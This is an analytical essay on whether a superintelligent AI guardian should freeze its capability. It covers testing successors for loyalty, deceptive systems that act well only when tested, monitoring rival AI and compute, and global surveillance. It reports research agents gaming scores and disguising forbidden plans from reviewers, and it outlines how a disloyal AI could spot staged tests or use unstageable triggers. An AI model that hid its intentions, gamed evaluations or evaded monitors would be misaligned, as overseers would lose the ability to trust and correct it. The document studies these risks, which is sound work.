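*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses how an institution run by AI of roughly human ability could keep the same goals for millions of years. Testing is one of the main tools it describes. A disloyal system would want to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so it would look for signs that a situation was staged. Testers who are at least as able as the system can find and remove any sign it could find, leaving it unsure whether it is being tested. They can also recognise a harmful action when the system takes it.

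A guardian has this advantage when it tests a copy of itself, even though both are superintelligent, because the advantage depends only on their relative capability. It loses the advantage when it tests a stronger successor, which might notice a flaw in the simulation that the guardian cannot see, behave perfectly until it has control, and then pursue other goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid such cases by never improving its AI.

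One suggestion for an institution that does want stronger AI is to take small steps. Each new system would be only slightly more capable than any one tester, and several testers with more computing power than the new system would check each of its decisions. The hope is that many fast testers together can outdo one slower, slightly more capable system. A guardian could repeat this at every upgrade, using the systems that had passed to test the next one.

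How well this works depends on how different the testers are. If ten testers each missed a certain flaw one time in five, independently of one another, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times. Ten copies of the same guardian would tend to miss the same flaws, so the chance of all ten missing one could remain close to one in five. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in plans to hand safety research to AI. AI research agents share training methods, data and even weights, so their uncertainties are correlated. A safety argument that treats those uncertainties as independent can be wrong even if each piece of evidence in it is correct. A guardian could train its testers separately, but then it would need to make sure that each of them was loyal.

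Some situations are also impossible to stage. A disloyal system could decide to misbehave only when it is shown the factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors easily, but its testers could not compute them to run the test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets something so unprecedented, and examining its internal computations. Testers would have a warning if they could see it trying to work out whether it was in a test. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build human-level AI transparent enough for this. They add that AI may by default become harder to analyse as it becomes more complex, which is a larger problem for a guardian than for the institution they describe.

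### What present AI can judge and repair

Recent experiments test some of these steps on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured how much of the gap the agents could close between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those sold commercially, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

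In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents proposed a training method, tried it, looked at the score and tried again. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

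In one experiment that comes close to the guardian's situation, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of improving the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a somewhat weaker system can make a stronger one behave considerably better, at least when the failures are known and measurable. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

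The guardian's most serious worry would be a successor whose goals differ slightly from its own in situations nobody has yet met, because no score measures that difference. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, along with cheating by the agents. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from these attempts. However, the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and an agent that tried harder might succeed.

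AI is weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers had preferred, using 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test is small, with an uncertainty of about ten percentage points for each model, and the researchers' preferences may be wrong. Still, this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with general capability, so a guardian could be superintelligent in most respects and still be a poor judge of its own safety research.

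### If the guardian solves alignment first

Salib's pause ends when the AI learns to align a stronger system, and a guardian might learn this sooner than people would. It is more capable than they are and can study its own code. If it has no serious rivals, it can also take its time. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution can use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years studying a single system. Once the guardian could align its successor reliably, it would have little reason to stay frozen, so the argument supports a temporary cap better than a permanent one. Scientific American reports that Anthropic took a similar view of present AI in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause so that alignment research could keep up.

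The guardian may find it hard to know whether it has succeeded in preserving its goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. When nobody can check a result well, mistakes go unnoticed and later work builds on them. A guardian that checks its own research would face this problem, with nobody more capable to consult. It might never upgrade if it demanded certainty, but accepting high confidence would leave some risk that its successor would have different goals.

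Capability may also advance faster than alignment. Chen and colleagues expect this because gains in capability are easier to measure, while some failures appear only in tasks that last days and take many long experiments to find. A guardian could then know how to build many designs but have good reason to trust only a few of them.

### Flaws that a cap preserves

A cap also preserves whatever is already wrong with the guardian. Fifty years of good behaviour don't prove that its goals are right, because those goals may lead to good results only in the situations it has met so far. A guardian that learned to value preventing deaths, with too little regard for freedom, might look excellent until it became able to prevent nearly all deaths by confining everyone.

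Testing each successor against the original does not remove this flaw, because the original is the standard. If a successor better understood what people want, the guardian might reject it as disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for keeping goals stable can block changes that come from reflection and learning, as well as changes nearly everyone would want to avoid.

However, upgrading does not reliably correct a guardian's flawed goal. Capability and goals are separate, so a more capable version may pursue the same flawed goal more effectively. In the confinement example, the flaw was harmless until the guardian became able to act on it, so a cap might have kept it harmless.

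People could point out a mistake in the guardian's goals and have it repaired without making the guardian more capable. Goertzel's Nanny has a rule requiring it to stay open to thoughtful people who think it has misread its instructions. In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal (Althaus 2011, *LINK*), the commenter jimrandomh called this rule a security hole, because it is very hard to make a system accept good corrections without also accepting bad ones. jimrandomh thought that taking suggestions only from a small group of trustworthy people might work, if they kept their values and sanity as they aged. The group would then be another possible source of catastrophe. But a guardian that accepts no corrections keeps any flaw it has for as long as it rules.

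### Whether a capped guardian is easier to align

Everything so far assumes someone has built a guardian that wants to protect people. Goertzel's case for the Nanny depends on such a guardian being much easier to build if it is capped, and several critics disagreed that it would be. In the discussion that Althaus started, Vladimir Nesov wrote that a Nanny seemed even harder to build than an AI that stays friendly through unlimited self-improvement. Nesov argued that giving a Nanny good goals is about as hard as giving them to any other AI, and that its designers also have to make it carry out one specific wish. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the weaker objection that the two tasks largely overlap.

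jimrandomh took a middle view and thought that freezing an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard for a short period of development and testing. An AI with full control of the world, however, would pose most of the same problems whether or not it was frozen. For example, the Nanny's rule against doing what most people would oppose offers little protection, because people's objections depend heavily on how someone presents an action to them. A system much cleverer than they are could present almost anything acceptably, or divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking parts. Its goals could also drift as the world changed, even if it never modified itself.

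Goertzel replies that the designers of a Nanny would not have to make its goals survive radical self-improvement. They would still have to give it the right goals and make those goals hold up when it gains control of the world. How much easier the cap makes the whole task depends on whether that work is harder than preserving goals through self-improvement, and nobody has yet done either.

The difficulty of building a good guardian is a weaker objection once one exists. Whether that guardian should cap its own growth depends partly on how its designers succeeded. If they used a general method they understood, the guardian may be able to use it on its successor, so it has less need of a cap. If they were lucky, the guardian should not expect the same luck with its successor, so freezing its capabilities looks better, although people would also have less reason to trust the guardian they were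 freezing.

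## Whether protection has a sufficient level of capability

A guardian that cannot rely on its successor gives up little by staying as it is, if it is already capable enough for its job. A level of capability is sufficient if further improvement would add little to protection. Whether such a level exists, and how high it is, depends on the threats the guardian must protect people from.

### Measuring what an upgrade adds

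If an upgrade leaves the guardian's goals intact, the protection it adds is the resulting drop in the chance of a catastrophe in the next century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 20% without a guardian and 1% with the present one, and that three more upgrades would lower it to 0.5%, 0.3% and then 0.25%. Creating the guardian removed 19 percentage points of risk, and the next upgrade would remove half a point. All future upgrades together could remove at most the one point that remains.

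How much protection an upgrade must add to be justified depends on its successor risk. Half a percentage point is not enough if that risk is 2%, but it is easily enough if the risk is 0.01%. A guardian that is bad at aligning successors therefore has a lower sufficient level of capability than one that is good at it.

Counting protection per upgrade is safer than counting it per unit of capability, because capability has no natural unit. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same progress in AI can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual chess rating, at a roughly steady rate. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so their strength has grown exponentially. A graph of protection against capability could likewise bend either way, depending on the scale used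 for capability. The amount of remaining risk can be measured without this ambiguity.

But the guardian cannot observe that amount directly. Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 6%, the world would have nearly a 1 in 20 chance of getting through fifty years unharmed. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the guardian is capable enough. It has to assess each danger separately and work out how much capability it needs to protect against it.

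### Fixed and moving targets

Some protective tasks have a fixed target, meaning that their difficulty does not depend on what the guardian does. An asteroid of a certain size on a certain course needs a certain push by a certain date, however capable the guardian becomes. Once the guardian can find every dangerous asteroid decades ahead and deflect it with a margin for error, more capability mostly reduces the resources the job takes.

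Surviving years without sunlight is similar. A large impact or volcanic eruption could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. To give eight billion people 600 grams of grain a day, the guardian would have to store about 1.75 billion tonnes for each year without a harvest. The stockpile would be enormous, but the guardian can calculate its size in advance.

Storing information safely, including a record of the guardian's own goals, is also a fixed task. The simplest method *AGI and Lock-in* describes is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies gets it wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The same method protects long computations if different machines repeat each step and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed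 grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation of 10^18 operations needs about 1.5 times as much as one of 10^12. These error rates don't hold if one event damages all the copies at once, so the guardian would have to keep them far apart.

For other tasks, the capability a guardian needs can rise because someone is trying to defeat it. An attacker who fails against one defence looks for a way around it, and may come back with better AI. Ord's chess example uses a simple model in which the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Suppose a guardian is 1,000 times as strong as its attackers, so that it loses about one contest in 1,000. If the attackers double their strength every year while the guardian stays the same, after ten years it will be losing about half its contests. If the guardian also doubles its strength every year, it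 will still lose only about one in 1,000. Even that may be too many, because the chance that at least one of 1,000 serious attacks succeeds is about 63%.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about ordinary uses of AI. They expect the mental work that today's models can do to become a cheap commodity, even if the best models stop improving. They make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber-defence, which may still require the strongest models available. Falling prices don't end such a contest, because they encourage both attackers and defenders to use far more AI.

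A guardian can sometimes slow the rise in the capability it needs by weakening its opponents, for example by controlling the materials for weapons. If it had no opponents, it would face only threats that require a fixed level of capability, and that level might be quite low.

### Bostrom's threshold

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a level of this kind the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a patient system that had those capabilities and understood existential risk could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe if it "faced no intelligent opposition or competition". A singleton is wise if it is patient enough, and knows enough about existential risks, to give substantial and well-directed attention to the very long-term consequences of its actions.

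Bostrom thought the threshold was low. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence is enough to exceed it, and so are some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. Bostrom suggested that people may have passed it 20,000 years ago, when their best tools were stone axes and fire. Natural dangers are small over the time a wise singleton would need, so it could put off synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence while it improved its education and collective decision-making.

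This is a good reason to think that protection from nature takes little capability, but it does not show that a guardian could permanently stop growing. The threshold concerns what a singleton could eventually achieve, including through abilities it has yet to develop. Bostrom expected a singleton above the threshold to keep gaining capability until it reached an extremely high level. A Stone Age singleton that never advanced beyond stone axes would have had no defence against a large asteroid. The threshold therefore supports a long delay better than a permanent cap.

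The condition about opposition also excludes most of what makes a guardian's job hard. A guardian operates among billions of people with their own aims, some of whom may want to build what it forbids. Bostrom treated abilities such as hacking and strategy as relative, so that a system has a "superpower" in one of these areas only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A guardian could be far above the threshold and still lack that advantage.

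*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a slight increase in brain size and complexity made humans so powerful. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. If so, a guardian's core could become much more intelligent without protecting people much better. One commenter on the notes argued that accumulated culture and knowledge, rather than changes in human intelligence, explain how much more people can do now than 20,000 years ago. A guardian with a frozen core could therefore still gain a lot by learning, but so could its opponents.

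### Whether human-level AI would be enough

*AGI and Lock-in* argues in more detail that a modest level of capability is enough, and it does consider opponents. It describes an institution that could keep its goals stable for millions of years and that has uncontested military and economic power. The institution's AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be enough to defend the institution for just as long, and that superintelligence does not seem important to their case.

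The institution would first copy everything it needed to rebuild itself, including its AI systems, and spread the copies across the Earth. A local disaster could then do the institution no lasting harm. Only a worldwide event or an intelligent opponent could destroy it.

Natural events on that scale are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse this century. If this risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving for a million years would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. To be confident of lasting that long, the institution would have to be tougher than humanity is now, and it probably would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy for a few years. Diseases would not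 infect it, and it could probably deflect asteroids. If these advantages cut the risk a hundredfold, its chance of surviving a million years would rise to about 99%. In one to two billion years, the ageing Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life, but by then the institution would have had ample time to spread to other solar systems.

The remaining threat comes from people and from AI that is not loyal to the institution. In the most extreme version of the argument, one loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. After five years at that rate,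 the surveillance would cost about $700 billion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a power of similar strength, or settling parts of space that it does not control.

The argument makes several assumptions that a guardian could not take for granted:

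- The institution is already dominant, so the argument does not cover how it got there.
- It can produce as many AI systems as it needs, and they stay loyal.
- Nobody else has much more capable AI. An AI of human ability might not understand what a superior one was doing, so the institution might have to ban superior AI.
- Its computers are secure. Finnveden and colleagues call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised.
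- It does not meet a powerful alien civilisation, which they expect to be at least billions of years away.
- It is willing to stagnate if necessary. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth because that would be compatible with no economic or technological progress at all.

A more basic difference is that the institution does not need people. If a plague killed everyone but left the computers running, the institution would survive, but a guardian would have failed. The institution can also recover from many mistakes by restoring what it lost from a copy and learning to do better, whereas a guardian cannot restore humanity from a copy. A guardian therefore needs more capability than the institution does, and *AGI and Lock-in* does not estimate how much more. A superintelligent guardian would start far above human level, which may or may not be enough.

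### The least capability that does the job

If a modest level of capability is enough, the danger of added power is also a reason to prefer it to a higher one. In *Minimality principle*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that whoever builds the first sufficiently advanced AI will be in such a dangerous position that making the AI slightly more powerful makes it slightly more dangerous. He concludes that the AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the AIs built just after it from destroying the world six months later.

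In an entry on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if its physical steps look riskier. His example is an AI that looks for strategies in every possible field at once. If such a search is dangerous, most of the AI's routine work should stay within one field. Wider searches should be rare, and the AI should need its operators' permission for each one.

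Yudkowsky wrote the principle for the first advanced AI and its builders. They would not yet know whether they had given the AI the right goals, and they would have only months before someone else built another. A guardian with fifty years of good service has a longer record and probably more time. But successor risk means making the guardian more powerful is still dangerous, so it also has reason to want no more capability than its job requires.

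A guardian's job is harder to define, though. The first AI would have one emergency to deal with, while a guardian has to protect people indefinitely against dangers that may grow, so the minimum capability that is enough this century may be too little in the next.

The advice about thinking applies more directly to a guardian. The guardian could track asteroids and manage food stores with systems that search only within their own field, and save wider searches for opponents who might try anything. This would make its everyday work safer without reducing what it could do in an emergency.

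### Limits on self-improvement

A cap would also sacrifice little if the guardian could not improve much anyway. How hard it is to become more capable is separate from how much protection the extra capability would add. An upgrade might take a century of research and then prevent a plague that nothing else could have stopped, or it might be easy to make and add no protection. Most research on limits deals with how hard it is to improve.

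Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a system cannot easily get better at prediction, which almost every goal requires, just by rewriting itself. The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in light of data *D*:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

A system that predicts in this way can improve in four respects. It can apply the rule more accurately, up to perfect accuracy. It can work faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior, *P*(*H*), would also help, but the system has no intelligent way of choosing one, because the prior is what it assumes before it sees any data. Finally, it can collect better data. Benthall sets no limit on this, but the system has to get the data from the outside world.

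Benthall also describes how self-improvement could fail to take off. Suppose that as a system's intelligence *I* rises, it puts more effort into improving itself, but improvement also gets harder. If both rise in a straight line, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. As *I* grows, the rate of improvement approaches *a*/*c*, so intelligence rises steadily instead of exponentially. It never stops rising, however, and Benthall accepts that the argument against an intelligence explosion is not decisive.

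A guardian could get around many of these limits by collecting data with its sensors and building hardware in its factories. Benthall's analysis is still useful for deciding how to improve protection. To predict the next engineered plague, for example, a guardian may gain more by monitoring laboratories than by redesigning its core.

Collecting data can be slow even for a very intelligent agent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. The agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, each test has a β + (1 − β)*r* chance of success. When *r* is 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 raises this chance from 19% to 91%, so discoveries come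 almost five times as fast. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 makes them only about 10% faster. Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests themselves. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect agent took about 95 times as long to finish in a physical setting as in a digital one, where tests were 100 times faster.

An agent with a β of 0.9 seems near a sufficient level partly because Luuk defines intelligence so that β cannot exceed 1. A more intelligent agent in the model cannot invent a quicker test or think of a hypothesis not already available to it, but a better guardian might do both. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital domains, where tests are fast. The limit therefore offers the least reassurance about cyberattacks, where the guardian's opponents can learn just as quickly.

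In the same simulations, very intelligent agents lost much of their advantage when certain steps required slow authorisation. In the digital setting, adding ten such checkpoints cut the advantage of an agent with a β of 0.9 over one with a β of 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A guardian might also be able to protect people, then, by controlling access to laboratories or large computers, without having to outthink everyone who wanted to use them.

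Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found four kinds of bound on self-improvement:

- **Computability:** under one proof's assumptions, a system that only modifies itself internally, a finite number of times, cannot reach a higher class of computational power.
- **Dynamics:** under certain conditions, physical limits and limits on information rule out runaway growth.
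- **Economics:** a shortage of computing power may hold back research even if AI supplies plenty of labour. Whitfill and Wu tested this with data from four leading AI developers, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.
- **Information:** one result implies that systems like today's language models cannot improve without limit by training on their own output. They would need a continuing signal from outside, or a way to build symbolic models.

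We cannot tell from any of these bounds how much protection the next upgrade would add. A system that cannot leave its computational class may still have enormous room to improve within it. The bound on information matters less for a guardian that constantly observes the world. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that the sceptical results do not limit what bounded self-improvement could achieve under human direction.

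*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines a singularity as capability becoming infinite within a finite time, and distinguishes it from growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Even if a singularity were ruled out, a rival whose capability grew faster than exponentially would still overtake a guardian that had frozen its own capability.

Diminishing returns don't necessarily stop growth either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that ideas get harder to find, partly because researchers can make each easy gain, such as removing duplicated text from training data, only once. In its model, progress still accelerates if gains in AI's efficiency and capability boost research enough to make up for this. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), growth can surge and then fade as a system approaches the limit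 of its current methods, but a major scientific advance may raise that limit.

Ord describes several ceilings at which growth might level off. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Growth might also stall much earlier, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. If everyone eventually reached the same ceiling, opponents could no longer improve, and a guardian with most of the world's resources might have enough capability even against them. But if the guardian had only reached the limit of one kind of chip or algorithm, a rival with a better kind could pass it. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where such limits begin to constrain growth. A common ceiling would give a guardian a good reason to stop growing once it got there, but no reason to stop earlier.

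### Five protective tasks

The value of more capability varies a great deal from one danger to another.

| Task | Is the target fixed? | What more capability buys |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Yes | Earlier warning and a cheaper deflection, then almost nothing |
| Stopping a pandemic | Mostly, if the disease is natural; no, if someone is designing it | Faster detection and treatment, and a lead over designers that the guardian has to keep renewing |
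| Repelling a cyberattack | No, except where a proof rules out an attack | Finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them |
| Finding a hidden AI project | No | Detecting fainter traces and recognising unfamiliar designs |
| Foreseeing a danger from unknown physics | Yes, but nobody knows where the target is | Possibly nothing, or possibly the only warning |

Asteroids are the clearest case of a threat for which some level of capability is sufficient. Pandemics are harder to classify, because a natural virus evolves without planning, while a person designing a virus can study the vaccines that already exist. Air-cleaning systems and sealed shelters can stop many new airborne diseases of either kind, so a guardian that built enough of them would have less need to outguess each designer. Vaccines still need testing in living bodies, which takes time even for a superintelligence.

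In cybersecurity, the same skill serves attackers and defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. An attacker with that ability could have exploited the flaws. But if the guardian proves that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, the proof holds against attackers of any ability. They would have to get in through something the proof did not cover, such as the hardware or a person with a password.

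No fixed level of capability is enough to protect against a hidden AI project, because the level the guardian needs depends on how capable the project is and how well hidden it is. Both may change while the guardian searches.

The laws of physics do not change in response to what the guardian does, so some level of understanding should be enough to foresee any danger they allow. But the guardian could not tell whether it had reached that level, because its estimate of the remaining risk would leave out any danger it could not conceive of. Thinking harder might not help without new experiments, and one of those experiments might itself cause a disaster. The guardian could ban risky experiments without becoming more capable, but it would have to know which ones were risky.

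## Rival AI under a capped guardian

The more capable a hidden AI project is, the more capable a guardian must be to stop it, so protection from other AI depends on how far the guardian is ahead of the strongest system that might oppose it. An AI that could overthrow every human government might pose no threat to a far more capable guardian, though that guardian would be helpless against an AI as far above it as it is above people. A guardian can stay ahead by growing faster than everyone else or by holding everyone else back, but if it caps itself, it can only hold others back.

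### How a cap on the guardian becomes a cap on the world

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI technology, and one way to do so is to prohibit all superior forms of AI. Even an institution with mediocre AI is at the cutting edge if nobody else has anything better. A guardian that stops growing can therefore stay there, but only by preventing everyone else from building more capable AI.

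Finnveden and colleagues also describe an institution that relies on less effective AI because that AI's goals are more stable. Better AI elsewhere would threaten the institution, so it might need enough surveillance to hold the whole world's technology to its own level. They regard this as a possible exception and think it fairly likely that an institution could avoid the problem. A capped guardian cannot avoid the problem, because it has also turned down more capable designs in favor of goals it trusts more.

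The limit on rival AIs has to be well below the guardian's strength, because the guardian needs time to react. If a hidden project doubled its strength every month and the guardian took six months to find and stop it, the project would grow 64-fold in the meantime. The limit would have to be about a sixty-fourth of the guardian's strength, or lower if several projects might join forces.

The ban would also cover AI built with good intentions. A guardian that refuses to trust a successor it has designed and tested itself has even less reason to trust an AI built by someone else. It would also have to limit anything that might exceed its level, such as surgically enhanced people or large teams of weaker AIs. Since the guardian is superintelligent, the permitted level could still be far above any AI of 2026, but people would lose more the longer the ban lasted.

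### What the guardian has to watch

Computing power is the easiest thing to monitor, because large computers need chips, buildings and electricity, but monitoring it still takes detailed records. Larsen and Dean propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing, recording for each job how long it ran, on which chips, who started it, and which model and data it used. They argue that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic version of this scheme, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

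An error of that size might be acceptable for a slowdown of a few years, but a guardian has to keep watch indefinitely. Suppose a hidden project has 6% of the computing power it would need today to build a rival. If better algorithms kept reducing the required computing power sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent AI, the project would have enough in about 19 months without adding any chips.

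More generally, let *N* be the computing power needed today to build a system that could challenge the guardian, *M* the most that anyone can gather unnoticed, and *g* the factor by which better algorithms reduce the need each year. A hidden project becomes possible after

*t* = ln(*N*/*M*) / ln *g* years.

If *M* is a millionth of *N* and *g* is 6, this takes 7.7 years. A guardian that learned to spot computers a thousand times smaller would gain less than four years. But if it slowed algorithmic progress to 10% a year, a hidden project would take 145 years to become possible, and at 1% a year it would take nearly 1,400. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a guardian planning to stay capped for centuries has to restrain research as well as hardware. Restraining research is harder and more intrusive, because someone can think of a better algorithm with only a notebook, although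 testing it usually takes a computer.

As the commenter backslashN describes Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI internationally, countries could safely publish their algorithmic advances because they would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. The monitored projects would have to advance quickly enough to stay ahead of the danger from unmonitored ones. backslashN fears that little time is left for this, given how little computing most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having needed more. Either way, a capped guardian could not use this plan for long, because its abilities would stay the same while the unmonitored projects caught up.

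The human brain gives some idea of how little computing a capable mind might need. *AGI and Lock-in* compares the brain to eight graphics chips, which together perform at least 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anthropic's models mostly stay below. Evolution gave the brain a head start, and one human mind is far less capable than a guardian. Still, a project that found an equally efficient way to learn could build human-level AI in an ordinary office, then use it to develop something stronger.

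The guardian must also watch for anyone leaving its reach, because they could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. It could ban unauthorised space travel or, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, settle all the accessible parts of space first. If it settled space, it could not run everything from Earth, because it would hear about a project four light-years away four years late, and its orders would take another four years to arrive. Each settlement would need its own copy of the guardian, and each copy would have to keep to the cap.

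A rival might escape control without leaving Earth. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. A guardian would have no laboratory to inspect and perhaps no human builder to question, so it would also have to track payments and network traffic.

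### Spotting a more capable rival

Goertzel considered the objection that an AI Nanny might fail to recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He replied that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works because the guardian would be watching the builders rather than the finished machine, and could notice an attempt to build a superintelligence without having to understand one.

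The reply is weaker if the builders have AI of their own, as people under a guardian would, up to the permitted level. The closer that level came to the guardian's, the less the builders would resemble chimps. People also pass on what they learn. A guardian that never changes may easily outwit the first generation of builders but struggle with the twentieth, which will have studied every project the guardian ever stopped. Goertzel's Nanny would be especially vulnerable because it would be only mildly superhuman.

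Goertzel allowed that the Nanny might meet an equal if someone sneaked past its defences and created a competitor, or if it encountered alien minds. Once a competitor became more capable than the guardian, the guardian would be in the chimps' position in the comparison, watching something it could not understand.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains why surveillance would then fail. A loyal AI watching a much more capable one may see everything the other does and still miss the intention behind an action or its consequences. For example, a rival might publish a useful method for designing medicines, knowing that laboratories would need a certain machine to use it and that the machine could also make weapons. Each step would look harmless to a guardian that could not see where the steps led.

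A rival could be dangerous without being better than the guardian at everything. Finnveden and colleagues describe the problem as a system that is much more capable "at some tasks". An AI that was worse than the guardian at engineering but far better at persuasion could turn people against it. The limit on others therefore has to hold separately for each dangerous skill, and evidence from current AI suggests that skills do not advance together. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Here the open-weight models are further behind in a dangerous skill, but they could as easily have been closer.

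A guardian might bar its own planning tools from any action whose effects it cannot work out, and it could apply the same rule to everyone. Nobody could then use a discovery that the guardian did not understand. The rule would hold back a rival only while the guardian was strong enough to enforce it.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that overthrowing the whole institution would probably take many actions with clear potential for danger, and that it could learn from each mistake it noticed. This is a good reason to expect a guardian to survive clumsy attempts. It is less reassuring about a project that looks like ordinary research until it succeeds, because the guardian might have no chance to learn from having allowed it.

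The guardian could design and test a stronger version of itself, leave it switched off, and use it only if a rival appeared. The guardian would then lose less relative capability under the cap, because it could quickly recover part of its lead. But it would have to notice the rival in time, and upgrading in a hurry would carry the successor risk it had been trying to avoid. A rival might also fake an emergency to make the guardian take that risk.

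### Restraint among several powerful AIs

If several AIs of similar strength exist, none of them can impose a cap on the rest. Each might want to stop improving but fear that the others will continue. Salib expects most AIs to want to hold back until they can align their successors, and argues that they might be able to do so together.

Salib distinguishes two kinds of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, because the winner could lose control of what it has built. A stag hunt may be somewhat easier to resolve, since the two sides only need to trust each other enough to hold back.

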